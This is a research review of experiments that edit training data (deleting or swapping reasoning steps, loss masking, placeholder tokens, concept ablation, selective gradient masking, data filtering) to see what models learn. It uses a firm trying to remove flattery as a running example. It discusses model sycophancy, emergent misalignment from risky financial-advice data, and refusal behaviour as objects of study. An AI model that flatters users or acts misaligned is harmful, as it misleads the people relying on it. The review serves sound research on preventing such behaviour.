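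The comparison also depends on how much of the trace was edited. With a third of the steps edited, the three structural edits gave scores between 62.3 and 63.7, about the same as the milder content edits. Structural edits did more harm only at 67% and above, and a content edit at 100% gave by far the worst result in the whole experiment. Replacing 70% of digits can't be equated with shuffling 67% of steps, so the experiment can't show whether structure or content matters more in general.

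Insertion also changes content, since it replaces a problem's own steps with steps from other problems. Both insertion and shuffling keep the trace long and break its logic, but a shuffled trace is still about the right problem, so comparing the two gives an estimate of how much the content matters. When all steps were edited, training on shuffled traces gave a score 11.6 points higher than insertion, which means relevant steps were better training material than irrelevant ones even when they were out of order.

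The first half of the claim holds up better. Order clearly affects what the model learns, and so does relevance. Shuffling keeps every step and the total length of the trace, changing only the order, yet average accuracy fell from 66.3 to 56.1. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points on MATH500 and 9.4 on OlympiadBench, neither of which depends on a handful of problems. More than 92% of the replies from models trained on shuffled steps opened with words like "Wait" or "Alternatively", before there was anything to reconsider.

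### Why some traces survive deletion

Deleting the same share of steps can harm one dataset much more than another. In *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026), Li, Xi and colleagues collected about 500,000 maths problems and had two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, solve them. They kept only traces with correct answers and fine-tuned smaller models on the traces from one model or the other. They then deleted a random 10% of the steps from every trace and fine-tuned again from the same starting models.

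Deletion hurt models trained on gpt-oss traces much more than those trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces, which lost little and sometimes improved on particular tests. The pattern was the same for Qwen3-8B with 20% or 30% of the steps deleted. At 20%, the model trained on DeepSeek-R1 traces improved on BeyondAIME, a difficult test, by 5% of its original score of 24.5, which is only a little over one point.

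Li, Xi and colleagues attribute the difference to redundancy. They had a language model label each step in 100 traces from each source. Of the DeepSeek-R1 steps, 33.3% proposed a new idea and 62.0% deduced something from what came before, compared with 22.5% and 74.6% for gpt-oss. DeepSeek-R1 also followed one new idea with another 53% of the time, compared with 34% for gpt-oss. Many of these ideas led nowhere, so a cut often removed a step that nothing later depended on.

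As a simplified example, suppose the last line of a solution depends on ten earlier steps and a researcher deletes each step independently with a probability of 10%. The chance that all ten survive is 0.9¹⁰, or about 35%. If each step's result also appears a second time elsewhere in the trace, the chance of losing both copies is 1%, so the chance that all ten results survive rises to 0.99¹⁰, or about 90%. Few of the traces used for training will then have a last line that depends on a missing result, even though the researcher has deleted the same share of steps.

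The DeepSeek-R1 traces were also longer, averaging about 260 steps in the labelled sample against about 113 for gpt-oss. A 10% cut therefore removed about 26 steps from a DeepSeek-R1 trace and about 11 from a gpt-oss trace, but the larger cut did less damage.

A second experiment, which removed whole traces, supports the explanation. The researchers ranked the DeepSeek-R1 traces by how many of their steps contained words such as "perhaps" and "another", which signal a new idea. Qwen3-8B averaged 57.4 on five tests after training on the full set, 59.6 after training on the half with the fewest such steps, and 56.2 after training on the other half. Both halves were the same size, so the amount of data can't explain the difference. Trace length can't explain it either, because removing the longest fifth of the traces lowered the average to 54.5, while removing the fifth with the most such steps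 raised it to 59.4.

The percentages in the two deletion studies aren't comparable because the studies used steps of different sizes. Li, Cao and colleagues divided traces at changes of direction, so one step could be a long stretch of calculation. In the newer study, a step could end at any line break, question mark or full stop. Deleting 10% of these shorter steps leaves gaps throughout the trace, whereas deleting 10% of the longer ones would remove a few whole passages.

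When a reasoning trace contains redundant steps, a model can still learn from one after another is deleted. A model that does just as well after the deletion may therefore still have learned from that kind of step. Replacing the step with filler wouldn't solve this problem, because its duplicate would remain in the trace.

### Swapping whole traces between mazes

A more drastic edit pairs each problem with the trace from a different problem. *Beyond Semantics* (Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues, 2025) trained models this way to find paths through mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. Its main results come from models with about 380 million parameters, trained from scratch.

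The correct traces came from A*, a standard search algorithm. A* keeps a list of cells it could explore next. For each, it adds the distance travelled from the start to an estimate of the distance left to the goal. It explores the cell with the lowest total, adds that cell's open neighbours to the list, and repeats until it reaches the goal. The trace records each operation with the cell's coordinates and both distances, so a program can check every line, which nobody can do reliably for a trace in ordinary English.

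The researchers trained one model on 500,000 mazes with correct traces and paths, one on the same mazes with the traces swapped between mazes, and one on paths alone. All the training paths were correct. On new mazes of the same kind, the model trained on correct traces found a valid path 79.9% of the time, compared with 83.3% for the one trained on swapped traces and 10.0% for the one trained on paths alone. The model trained on swapped traces never wrote a valid trace for the maze it was solving, and instead wrote out a search of some other maze before giving its path.

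Swapped traces had an even larger advantage over correct ones when models were trained on a second style of maze, with loops and open areas. Accuracy on that style was 56.2% with correct traces and 89.1% with swapped ones. A repeat with different initial weights gave 64.9% and 86.8%. Reinforcement learning on a further 10,000 mazes of the first style raised accuracy from 83.3% to 99.5% for the model trained on swapped traces, and from 79.9% to 89.6% for the model trained on correct ones.

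The skill disappears when the researcher removes the trace and survives when a similarly long search of another maze replaces it. The reasoning used for flattery can't settle whether the trace's meaning matters here, because it requires neutral filler, and a search of another maze contains useful information for a model that starts out knowing nothing. It shows which coordinates are next to each other and that a route never passes through a wall. It also gives the model thousands of extra tokens to learn from per maze.

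Valmeekam and colleagues also ran a smaller version of the experiment on a pretrained model, which is a better guide to what swapped traces do in fine-tuning. They trained LoRA adapters for Qwen3-8B on 50,000 mazes of the first style, with the searches written out in English. The model solved 1.3% of such mazes before training. It solved 100.0% after training with correct traces, 98.0% with swapped traces and 99.7% with no traces. The researchers regard this as consistent with their main finding, since the model was again highly accurate after training on irrelevant traces. But it did just as well without traces, so the experiment doesn't show that the swapped traces helped.

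The fine-tuned models differed more on mazes with longer corridors and fewer branches, which none of them had seen in training. The model trained on correct traces scored 99.3%, compared with 76.6% for swapped traces and 78.2% for no traces. On these mazes, the meaning of the trace added over 20 points, and an irrelevant trace did not help. The researchers caution that Qwen may already have seen maze problems in pretraining, which would help explain why it learned so much from paths alone.

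### Swapping only some of the traces

Valmeekam and colleagues also trained models from scratch on 50,000 mazes, varying the share of traces that were swapped. As that share rose, accuracy fell and then recovered, and the model trained entirely on swapped traces did at least as well as the one trained on correct traces. They suggest that the traces' consistency matters more than their correctness.

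Their figures allow a closer look. The researchers report how many correct paths followed a valid trace, so the two kinds of success are easy to separate:

| Share of traces swapped | Mazes solved | With a valid trace | With an invalid trace |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 64.7% | 54.9% | 9.8% |
| 50% | 61.8% | 50.2% | 11.6% |
| 75% | 60.0% | 18.2% | 41.8% |

Total accuracy hardly changes across the table, but how the models reach it does. With up to half of the traces swapped, a model solved few mazes unless it had first written a valid search, but with three-quarters swapped, it solved most of them without one. When traces are usually relevant, it helps to rely on them, though a model that does so will fail when it writes an irrelevant one. Once most traces are irrelevant, the model does better by learning to ignore them. Two models with the same accuracy can therefore have learned different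 things from their traces, which a researcher who recorded only accuracy would miss.

### Swapping traces in grade-school maths

Flawed traces might do less harm on mazes than on other tasks, so *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) repeated the experiment on word problems. It also trained models from scratch, with 124 million parameters. The problems come from iGSM, a program that generates questions about invented quantities, such as the number of organs in all the manatees of a salt marsh. A correct trace works out one quantity per sentence from quantities it has already found. All arithmetic is modulo 23, so the count restarts at zero on reaching 23, and 21 + 18 gives 16.

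Training used problems with up to 15 operations, and the tests went up to 23. The no-trace model learned to give only the answer.

| Training traces | Up to 15 operations | Exactly 15 | Exactly 23 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 100.0% | 98.8% | 58.0% |
| Swapped | 81.7% | 19.9% | 17.4% |
| None | 87.6% | 24.7% | 17.7% |

The 81.7% is weak evidence that irrelevant traces work, because most of the problems in that column are short. The swapped model solved almost every problem with up to four operations, but only 30% of those with eleven and 20% of those with fifteen. A program that always answered zero would be right about 15% of the time, because multiplying anything by zero gives zero and so zeros spread through the calculations. On the hardest problems, neither the swapped model nor the one without traces did much better than that.

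Differences in length don't explain the failure. In another version of the experiment, each problem got a trace from a different problem with the same number of operations. Accuracy was 81.4% on problems of up to 15 operations and 17.1% on the hardest, nearly the same as with traces borrowed at random.

Chance doesn't explain the main gap either. Two models trained on correct traces with the same recipe scored 58.0% and 47.3% on the hardest problems, so a ten-point difference on these problems could be chance. But even the lower score is about 30 points above that of the model trained on swapped steps.

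A model's fixed depth may explain why short problems are easy without a relevant trace. To produce each token, these models pass the text through 12 layers, each building only on the results of earlier layers. That allows a few dependent calculations but not fifteen. If the model writes a result down, it can start the next calculation from there instead of working everything out at once. Puduppully and colleagues suggest that this is also why their results differ from those on mazes. A new style of maze changes the layout of the same grid, whereas a harder word problem needs a longer chain of calculations.

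### Scrambling the start of a trace

Puduppully and colleagues also tested a filler closer to random padding. They shuffled the tokens of the opening sentences in each trace and left the rest intact. This kept the vocabulary and length but made the opening unreadable. Because they shuffled whole sentences, the mildest version, labelled 10%, affected 21% of the tokens.

That version did no measurable harm. The model solved 98.5% of problems with fifteen operations, against 98.8% with clean traces. A model trained with 30% of the sentences scrambled still solved 74.9%, three times as many as the model trained without traces. None of these models wrote a trace that passed the checking program, because their traces all began with gibberish, like those in their training data.

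Redundancy may again be responsible. The first sentences of an iGSM trace often copy a number from the question, so scrambling them hides only what the model can find elsewhere. Later sentences also repeat the values they use. A line such as "m = Q + w = 21 + 18 = 16" gives two earlier results even if the sentences that produced them are unreadable. The model still has to work out those results without writing them down, but it can do this for a few operations.

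The model trained on fully scrambled traces did worse than the one trained on answers alone, with 66.6% accuracy against 87.6% on problems of up to 15 operations. On problems longer than those in training, models trained with 75% or more of the sentences scrambled mostly failed to finish their replies. A model that learns to write scrambled text also has to learn when to stop, and if it never reaches an answer it scores zero, even on problems it could have solved.

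### Comparing each filler with removal

Most of the apparent disagreement between the studies disappears when removal is the baseline. Foreign steps ruined a fine-tuned chat model's maths performance, while foreign traces did not seem to hurt a maze solver. The table covers the arms in which researchers removed or replaced the whole trace.

| Experiment | Intact | Removed | Swapped | Swapped minus removed |
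|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li, Cao and colleagues: four maths tests, fine-tuned | 66.3 | 49.5 | 44.5 | −5.0 |
| Puduppully and colleagues: up to 15 operations, from scratch | 100.0 | 87.6 | 81.7 | −5.9 |
| Puduppully and colleagues: 23 operations, from scratch | 58.0 | 17.7 | 17.4 | −0.3 |
| Valmeekam and colleagues: familiar mazes, fine-tuned | 100.0 | 99.7 | 98.0 | −1.7 |
| Valmeekam and colleagues: long-corridor mazes, fine-tuned | 99.3 | 78.2 | 76.6 | −1.6 |
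| Valmeekam and colleagues: familiar mazes, from scratch | 79.9 | 10.0 | 83.3 | +73.3 |

In five of the six rows, an irrelevant trace was no better than none and may have been slightly worse. The drop in performance compared with intact traces depended mainly on how much the model needed a trace. A pretrained model that can solve a maze from a list of its walls loses almost no performance, while a small model facing a chain of 23 calculations loses nearly all of it.

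The exception is the maze solver trained from scratch, where the unusual result is the 10.0 for removal. The fine-tuned model shows that paths alone can teach the task, so the small model may have had too little data. It trained on 500,000 different mazes, while the word-problem models saw about 51 million problems, each newly generated. If so, searches from other mazes could have helped by teaching the rules of the grid, even though they stood between a maze and its path.

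A researcher could test this by giving the small model the same foreign searches as separate training examples and the mazes with paths alone. If accuracy rose to about 80%, the model had needed what the searches teach about grids. If it stayed near 10%, the model must benefit from having text between the question and the answer, perhaps because it gives room for extra calculation. Puduppully and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which meaningless filler tokens helped in this way on some tasks, mainly those that a model can split into parts and work on simultaneously. The filler didn't help on their own word problems, which consist largely of calculations that have to happen in order.

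In every experiment in the table, the models were trained to write the swapped text and then wrote something like it at test time. Masking that text from the loss is harder when it is a whole trace than when it is a 40-token compliment. A model trained with the entire trace masked isn't trained to write that part of the reply, so at test time it might reason in its old style or write nothing. To match the training conditions, the tester would have to supply an unrelated trace with each question.

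## Hiding content from the loss, the context or the activations

A model can learn from a passage by being trained to predict it and by using it as context for predicting later text. Loss masking prevents the first but keeps the passage in context, while replacing the passage with a placeholder prevents both. Researchers have tried these methods on medical text and hospital records. Other methods leave the data unchanged and alter the model's activations or gradients during training, which can help when nobody can label the target content reliably.

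### Producing and reading

Suppose a training text contains the sentence "She took insulin because her blood sugar was high", and the researcher masks "insulin" from the loss. Training no longer pushes the model to write "insulin" after "She took", but it still pushes the model to predict "blood sugar" with "insulin" in view, so the model can learn that the two are related. The model may later be able to say what insulin does. It would have more trouble naming insulin as a treatment for high blood sugar, because it wasn't trained to write the word. If a placeholder replaces "insulin" in the text, the model can't learn from this sentence what insulin does or when to name it.

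A model can still learn from a word masked from the loss, because gradients from later words reach the parameters that process it, including its embedding (the list of numbers that represents a token inside the model). If a placeholder replaces the word, the model no longer processes the original.

Masking a word also makes a model less likely to write it. Training lowers the score of every token except the correct one, so if "insulin" is masked throughout the data, its score only falls. A model trained from scratch this way would almost never write the word, however much it had learned about insulin from the rest of the text.

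Removal also trains the model to skip the removed content. In the flattery data, loss masking leaves positions 81 to 120 without any training signal, so nothing there discourages the model from starting a compliment. Removal moves the refund sentence up to position 81, so the 250 shortened responses train the model to write it there instead of a compliment. For this reason alone, flattery could fall further than under loss masking.

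The last two methods in the table keep the data intact and act inside the model.

| Method | Practice at producing the content | Chance to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Loss masking | No | Yes |
| Placeholder, masked from the loss | No | No |
| Placeholder, included in the loss | No, but the model practises the placeholder | No |
| Concept ablation | Yes, with a concept suppressed | Yes, with a concept suppressed |
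| Selective gradient masking | Only in parameters that the researcher later deletes | Only in parameters that the researcher later deletes |

### Medical words in pretraining

Rathi and Radford tested loss masking and a placeholder on the same content. They pretrained models with 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters on FineWeb-Edu, a collection of educational web pages, and tried to keep them from learning medicine without harming their knowledge of biology. They counted symptoms, treatments, human physiology and virology as medicine, which made it hard to separate from biology.

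One arm masked the loss on medical tokens. The placeholder arm, which the paper calls removal, masked the loss and also replaced each of those tokens with a special "hidden" token. Another arm dropped whole documents that a classifier had marked as medical.

Dropping documents is an imprecise way to remove medical content because about 77% of the documents contained at least one medical token. The document classifier marked 18% of documents as medical, but only half of the tokens in those documents were medical.

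The researchers labelled single tokens with a sparse autoencoder, which splits a model's activations into thousands of features, many with a recognisable meaning. They had Claude models describe the features of an existing autoencoder for Gemma 2 9B and pick out 600 medical ones. A token counted as medical if it strongly activated at least two of these features. It also counted if it activated one of them and was next to a medical token, so that the labels covered all of "insert the catheter" and not just the last word.

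Running a 9-billion-parameter model over the whole corpus would have taken too much compute, so the researchers labelled a sample and used it to train a classifier on top of a 224-million-parameter model that reads text in both directions. On web pages, the classifier reached an F1 score of 0.894. This score runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the classifier misses medical tokens or flags others by mistake.

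Rathi and Radford measured the effect of each edit as a compute slowdown:

slowdown = compute used to train the filtered model / compute an unfiltered model needs to reach the same medical loss

For the largest models, the slowdown was over 7,000-fold with the placeholder and about 30-fold with document filtering. An unfiltered model could match the placeholder model's medical loss with less than 1/7,000 of the compute. Both slowdowns grew with model size.

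Some of the 7,000 may reflect the model giving low scores to words it never practised, rather than missing knowledge. Rathi and Radford recognise that loss is an awkward measure when training has acted on it directly, so they also gave their 1.8-billion-parameter models exam questions. Both token arms scored close to chance on two medical exams, and did worse than the document-filtered model on the American one. Their scores fell slightly in biology and not noticeably in other subjects. The token arms therefore did lack medical knowledge, although scores near chance can't show which of them knew less.

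The models' answers to everyday health questions were mostly nonsense. When asked how adults get botulism, the loss-masking model listed bullying, peer pressure and social media as causes, and the placeholder model described cell division. When asked how to tell a cold from Covid, both wrote about low temperatures. The loss-masking model did mention that Covid is a virus, which it could have learned from masked text that stayed in its context, but one answer is weak evidence of this.

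### How much the models learned by reading

The gap between the two token arms, loss masking and placeholders, was clearest when Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the models on medical papers until they matched the unfiltered model's medical loss. For comparison, they gave the same training to a model that had learned medicine normally and then undergone RMU, an unlearning method that scrambles a model's internal representation of unwanted material. At 1.8 billion parameters, the document-filtered model needed 1.5 times as many tokens as the RMU model, the loss-masking model 3 times as many, and the placeholder model 13 times as many.

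The placeholder model therefore needed about 4.3 times (13/3) as much medical text as the loss-masking model. Neither had been trained to predict medical words, so the loss-masking model's advantage probably came largely from having them in its context. The placeholder token could also have contributed to the gap, because it removed context for the remaining words and marked every place where medical content had been.

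The researchers also trained chat versions of the models to refuse health questions and answer ordinary ones. Over three seeds, the placeholder model refused new health questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more ordinary questions. The loss-masking model refused health questions slightly less often than the unfiltered one.

Rathi and Radford suggest that a model that lacks medical knowledge is better at recognising medical questions because it only has to distinguish words it has trained on from words it hasn't. In a test on 61-million-parameter models, those trained with token filtering separated medical from non-medical text about as well as an unfiltered model, but were much worse at separating neurology from infectious disease. Medical words would stand out less to a loss-masking model because they were still in its context during training.

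### What may not carry over to fine-tuning

Before fine-tuning starts, a model has usually been trained on text about medicine, flattery and most other topics. Hiding a word for a few epochs can't erase what the model has already learned about it, so the placeholder's advantage in refusal training would probably disappear. Rathi and Radford's results also suggest that later edits have less effect, and fine-tuning comes after all of pretraining. When they started masking 40% of the way through pretraining, the slowdown shrank by about a factor of ten.

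The hidden token poses a separate problem because it would be new to the model. A model has time to learn how to treat a new symbol over billions of tokens of pretraining, but the firm's run has only 60 updates, so the token's effect could be closer to that of noise used as filler.

Learning medical knowledge is also different from learning a habit. A pretrained model can already write compliments, so a fine-tuning experiment tests whether training makes them more frequent. Rathi and Radford expect their results to extend to undesirable traits, but they tested only knowledge. In fine-tuning, the gap between loss masking and a placeholder could be much smaller than 4.3-fold, unless the data contain facts that are new to the model.

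### Identifiers in hospital records

In *Towards the Anonymization of the Language Modeling*, Boutet, Magnana and Sénéchal (2025) fine-tuned three BERT-family models on 928 hospital discharge summaries. The names and other personal details in the summaries were realistic substitutes for the originals, so the researchers could study leaks without exposing anyone.

During training, BERT-type models fill in a hidden 15% of the words in a text, using the words on both sides. A word is therefore sometimes a target and sometimes context, and the researcher can control the two roles separately.

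One arm of the experiment used ordinary fine-tuning, and another replaced direct identifiers, such as names, dates and phone numbers, with "X". The researchers' own method left every word in the input but never trained the model to fill in an identifier, which is the closest equivalent of loss masking in this kind of model. The method also protected indirect identifiers, which are words that occur in only one patient's records. For example, the word "vertebra" points to a patient if no other patient's records mention it. Such words made up 60% of the distinct words in the data but less than 3% of the running text.

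After 16 epochs of ordinary fine-tuning, the largest model, RoBERTa Large, had predicted about 8% of the identifiers at least once. The figure was just under 6% with "X" and about 1% when training never used identifiers as targets. The identifiers repeated most often in the records leaked most.

Boutet and colleagues also tried to work out whose records the models had been trained on. They counted how many of each patient's indirect identifiers a model predicted, and guessed that patients with high counts had been in the training data. The table gives the share of training patients this attack identified when it wrongly flagged 1% of the other patients.

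| Model | Ordinary fine-tuning | Direct identifiers replaced with "X" | Identifiers read but never predicted |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, 110 million parameters | 10.9% | 15.3% | 1.7% |
| DistilRoBERTa, 66 million | 13.3% | 8.3% | 3.1% |
| RoBERTa Large, 340 million | 31.1% | 26.6% | 2.3% |

Replacing names with "X" gave little protection, because the text still contained indirect identifiers that could reveal who the patient was. For BERT, the attack worked better than it had after ordinary fine-tuning, but this could be chance, since 1% of 928 records is only about nine.

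These results don't establish that reading is safer than replacement, because the two arms protected different words. Boutet and colleagues attribute the difference in leaks to the indirect identifiers, which the "X" arm left unprotected. To isolate the effect of reading, a comparison would have to apply both edits to the same list of words.

The tests also measured only whether a model produced identifiers. A model that reads a patient's name while predicting the rest of the record could learn which diagnosis goes with that name, just as it could learn what insulin does. To detect this, a researcher would have to test whether the model predicts the diagnosis more accurately when given that name than when given an unfamiliar one. The low leak rates show only that reading identifiers rarely taught the models to write them.

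Hiding the identifiers also reduced accuracy. With "X" in the text, RoBERTa Large filled in 79% of hidden words correctly after 16 epochs, compared with 83% after ordinary fine-tuning. Boutet and colleagues attribute the drop to the missing context. On two classification tasks, all three arms had the same F1 scores, 0.86 for identifying conditions linked to obesity and 0.60 for smoking status. But the researchers retrained the model's last layer for these tasks, which might have evened out small differences.

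Boutet and Magnana used the same records to test their unlearning method, and included GPT-2, which, unlike BERT, generates text from left to right. In their privacy-preserving arm, they replaced each direct or indirect identifier with a padding token that the loss ignored, much like Rathi and Radford's hidden token. GPT-2 predicted words less accurately than BERT, and they again attribute this to the missing context. But GPT-2 uses only the words before a gap, while BERT uses those on both sides, so comparing them can't show how much removing the identifiers reduced accuracy. Plain loss masking would have left the identifiers in GPT-2's context and matched the BERT arm more closely.

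### Suppressing a concept during fine-tuning

A researcher can also leave both the text and the loss unchanged and stop the model from using a concept while it trains. Many concepts correspond roughly to a direction in the model's activations. If u is a vector of length 1 pointing in that direction and h is an activation, a common way to suppress the concept is to replace h with:

h′ = h − (h · u)u

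The product h · u measures how strongly the concept is present, and the subtraction sets this product to zero. If the researcher does this throughout fine-tuning, the model can't lower its loss by using that direction and has to fit the data in some other way.

Casademunt and colleagues used concept ablation on two tasks where more than one rule fits the training data. In one, the data contained misleading correlations with gender. Ablation stopped the model from relying on them, and the model performed well on data without those correlations. In the other, the model had to learn to answer the intended multiple-choice question and ignore a second one. Ablation succeeded in 10 of 16 versions of this task, so it doesn't work reliably even when the researcher knows what to suppress.

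Deleting examples wouldn't help with such a task if every example fitted both rules, but editing the words inside them might. Concept ablation also doesn't need a label on each example. Its errors come instead from the chosen direction, which may miss part of the concept or include something else. For example, a direction for flattery might also cover ordinary friendliness.

Concept ablation during fine-tuning, like ablation after training, could show the firm that the habit depended on a flattery direction, but not which part of the dialogues had taught it.

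### Labelling errors

Every edit to the data depends on finding the target content. If the firm overlooks 25 of the 250 compliments, models in every arm meant to exclude compliments will still learn flattery from those 25. A person can check 1,000 dialogues by reading them, but a pretraining corpus is too large for that.

Rathi and Radford tested the effect of mistakes by flipping some of their classifier's labels at random. If the classifier is right with probability a and the researcher flips a share r of its labels, the error rate becomes:

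error = (1 − a)(1 − r) + ar

Their classifier had an accuracy of 0.89, so flipping 10% of labels raised the error rate from 11% to about 19%. Even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective, but further errors mattered less once the rate was high. Flagging more borderline tokens compensated for a poor classifier but worsened performance on everything else. For the firm, a similarly broad rule would catch more compliments but also delete harmless sentences.

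Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, propose a method that tolerates missed examples, called selective gradient masking. It reserves a small part of the network for the target content and works as follows:

- On text labelled as target content, training computes all the gradients but sets those outside the reserved part to zero, so only the reserved part learns.
- On text that is clearly something else, the reserved part is switched off, so the rest of the network learns to work without it.
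- On unlabelled text, the whole network trains normally.
- After training, the researcher sets the reserved parameters to zero.

Labelled target content therefore can't teach the rest of the network anything, whether through reading or producing.

Shilov and colleagues tested this on a 64-million-parameter model trained from scratch on children's stories in English and Spanish, with the aim of removing Spanish. When 1% of the Spanish text had no label, selective gradient masking removed Spanish almost as well as a perfect filter, and better than a filter that let the same 1% through. The researchers corrected the models' token scores after training, so that a model wouldn't seem ignorant of Spanish merely because it gave Spanish words very low probabilities. Masking made the model somewhat worse at English. Its final English loss was about the same as that of the model trained with the imperfect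 filter four-fifths of the way through training.

The leakage rate measures how much the missed text taught the rest of the network. With 20% of the Spanish unlabelled, the model trained normally on 144 million Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it knew about as much Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 such tokens, so the leakage was 965,000/144,000,000, or about 0.7%. With data filtering, the leakage is 100% by definition, because a missed token teaches the model as much as any other. Leakage fell as models grew from 8 million to 64 million parameters.

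Spanish text that the labels miss does little harm because, once the reserved part of the model has specialised in Spanish, that text produces its largest relative updates there. Across a wide range of error rates, selective gradient masking removed more of the model's Spanish than filtering did, unless the filter caught every Spanish text. However, masking usually left the model somewhat worse at English.

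In a larger test with real labelling errors, Shilov and colleagues trained a 254-million-parameter model on Wikipedia and tried to remove biology, using labels for whole articles. These labels miss facts about biology in articles on other subjects. The table gives the compute penalty, which is how much less compute an ordinary model would have needed to reach the same loss.

| Test articles | Biology articles filtered out | Biology and related fields filtered out | Selective gradient masking |
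|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 95% | 96% | 99% |
| Medicine, chemistry and environment | 7% | 67% | 38% |
| Culture, geography and history | −10% | −15% | 5% |

A penalty of 95% corresponds to a 20-fold slowdown and one of 99% to about 100-fold. The negative penalties arise because the filtered runs had as many training steps as the others and spent them all on the remaining subjects. Selective gradient masking removed the most biology and kept much more of the related fields than the stricter filter did. When the researchers later fine-tuned the models on a mixture that was half biology, the models trained with gradient masking and with the stricter filter each took 350 steps to catch up with an ordinary model. The model trained with the narrower filter took 325 steps, and one unlearned with RMU took only 50.

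One training run produces two models to compare, one with the reserved part and one without it. In the main version of the Wikipedia experiment, however, the model with the reserved part can't be used in place of a model trained on the full data. It had a biology penalty of 85% even before the deletion, because only a small part of the network had been allowed to learn from the biology articles. Looser versions reduced the penalty before deletion to 30%, but they also reduced the penalty after deletion, to 88%.

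The firm might also have too few updates for this to work. Missed compliments would go to the reserved part only after that part had specialised in flattery. Shilov and colleagues' models had whole pretraining runs in which to specialise, but the firm would make only 60 updates to a model that can already flatter, so the missed compliments might change the rest of the network first.

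## When a behaviour survives the removal of its apparent source

Suppose the firm cuts all 250 compliments and the new model still flatters in 29% of its replies. At least three explanations predict this null result, so the firm needs more experimental arms to tell them apart.

### Three explanations and two more arms

The rest of the data may also teach the behaviour. In the firm's dialogues, the warm tone could teach flattery even without the compliments, much as a repeated step in a reasoning trace makes up for a deleted one. Alternatively, the starting model may already have the habit, and any training that turns it into an assistant brings it out. Or the remaining text may teach the behaviour through a pattern that the censor can't detect, such as a slight preference for certain words that no reader would connect with flattery.

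Two more experimental arms would distinguish between these explanations. In one, the firm fine-tunes on the same number of plain answers from an unrelated source, such as questions about a technical manual. In the other, it keeps the edited dialogues but has people rewrite every response in their own words, preserving the meaning and tone.

| Explanation | Flattery after plain, unrelated answers | Flattery after rewriting |
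|---|---|---|
| The rest of the data teaches it | Low | High |
| The starting model already had it | High | High |
| The text contains a hidden carrier | Low | Low |

A behaviour can survive for more than one reason. If flattery was at 5% before fine-tuning and rises to 15% with plain answers and 29% after rewriting, the starting model probably accounts for about 10 points and the visible content of the dialogues for most of the rest.

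Testing the starting model is a poor substitute for the first of these arms, because a model with little training as an assistant often fails to answer the question and so has few opportunities to flatter.

### The OLMo 3 filtering study

Rosser and Lee, in *Data filtering works a lot worse than you would expect*, found this kind of null result for most of the behaviours they studied. They started from the mid-trained version of OLMo 3 7B, an open model, and fine-tuned rank-64 adapters on about 25,000 examples, a 1% sample of the model's official fine-tuning data. They chose seven behaviours that differed before and after fine-tuning: bold formatting, presenting both sides of an issue, citing ethical frameworks, leaning liberal, favouring the Chinese government's positions, telling users that their feelings are valid, and refusing harmful requests. They tested each behaviour with 100 questions,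 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the answers.

They then scored every training example for its likely influence on each behaviour, using four kinds of method. A language model read the example and gave it a score from −5 to 5. A probe, a simple classifier trained on the model's activations, measured how closely the example resembled responses that showed the behaviour. A third method checked whether fine-tuning had shifted the activations on that example in the same direction as on prompts that bring out the behaviour. The fourth, EKFAC, used gradients to estimate how much the example had influenced the model's answers.

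For each method, Rosser and Lee removed the 10% of examples with the highest scores, and separately the top 25%, retrained from the same starting model, and compared the results with removing the same share at random. Apart from refusal, the behaviours generally fell no further than they did under random removal. For "both sides" answers, they kept removing data in order of the language model's scores. The behaviour declined, but it declined equally when they removed random examples, so the decline depended on how much data was left.

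The result for validating feelings is the most surprising. Only about 0.2% of the examples (50 of 25,000) contained "valid" along with a word such as "feelings". The 2,500 removed examples could have included all 50, yet the model told users that their feelings were valid as often as before. However, the language model that scored the examples was told to look for indirect influence, such as deference or hedging, and to ignore an example's topic. It may have ranked a deferential answer about something else above one that contained the phrase. Searching for the phrase and deleting every match would be a more direct test.

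Removing the examples that the probe had picked for ethical frameworks reduced that behaviour, but the result was misleading because the model also scored like the starting model on every other behaviour. Fine-tuning had apparently not made it much of an assistant.

### Did the scoring methods work?

The null results would mean little if the methods couldn't find responsible examples anywhere, so Rosser and Lee tested them on a mixture with a known cause. They combined 6,000 examples of risky financial advice, which cause emergent misalignment, with 6,000 ordinary chat examples, which don't. They then used each method to remove half of the mixture.

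| Examples removed by | Risky examples left | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 6,000 | 18.7% |
| Random choice | 2,981 | 13.9% |
| EKFAC | 1,751 | 12.2% |
| Activation shifts | 1,942 | 6.1% |
| Probe | 1,417 | 2.7% |
| Language model | 163 | 0.0% |
| Known source | 0 | 0.0% |

The language model and the probe clearly worked. EKFAC left fewer risky examples than the activation method did, but the resulting misalignment rate was twice as high. Either some risky examples matter much more than others, or the difference is due to chance, since the test used only eight questions.

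This control shows that the methods can find an obvious cause that makes up half the data, but not that they can find 50 relevant examples among 25,000. To test that, a researcher could plant a distinctive habit, such as ending answers with a particular proverb, in 50 examples and see whether the same methods find them.

### Behaviours that any fine-tuning brings out

Rosser and Lee also tested unrelated data by fine-tuning one copy of the same starting model on coding problems alone and another on reasoning and science problems alone. Most of the behaviours came back, including the liberal lean and the "both sides" answers, even though programming exercises rarely call for either. Bold formatting and validating feelings were weaker than after training on the full mixture, and refusal didn't increase at all.

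These results favour the second explanation for most of the behaviours. OLMo 3's midtraining had already included a lot of instruction-following and reasoning data, some from the same sources as the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning then made the model stay in the role of an assistant more consistently. The share of its test answers that were usable as an assistant's reply rose from 14.5% to 49%.

A check that takes less compute supports the same conclusion. Rosser and Lee started the untuned model's reasoning with "Okay", a common opening for such text, or counted only its usable answers. For some behaviours, this eliminated the difference between the untuned and fine-tuned models. A difference remained for bold formatting, validating feelings and refusal, the same three behaviours that training on code had brought out least.

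They then fine-tuned a version of OLMo 3 that had not been through midtraining, for four times as long. Removing the top-scored examples worked somewhat better on this model, especially for validating feelings, which is what one would expect if midtraining had supplied part of the habit. Filtering still worked less well than they had expected.

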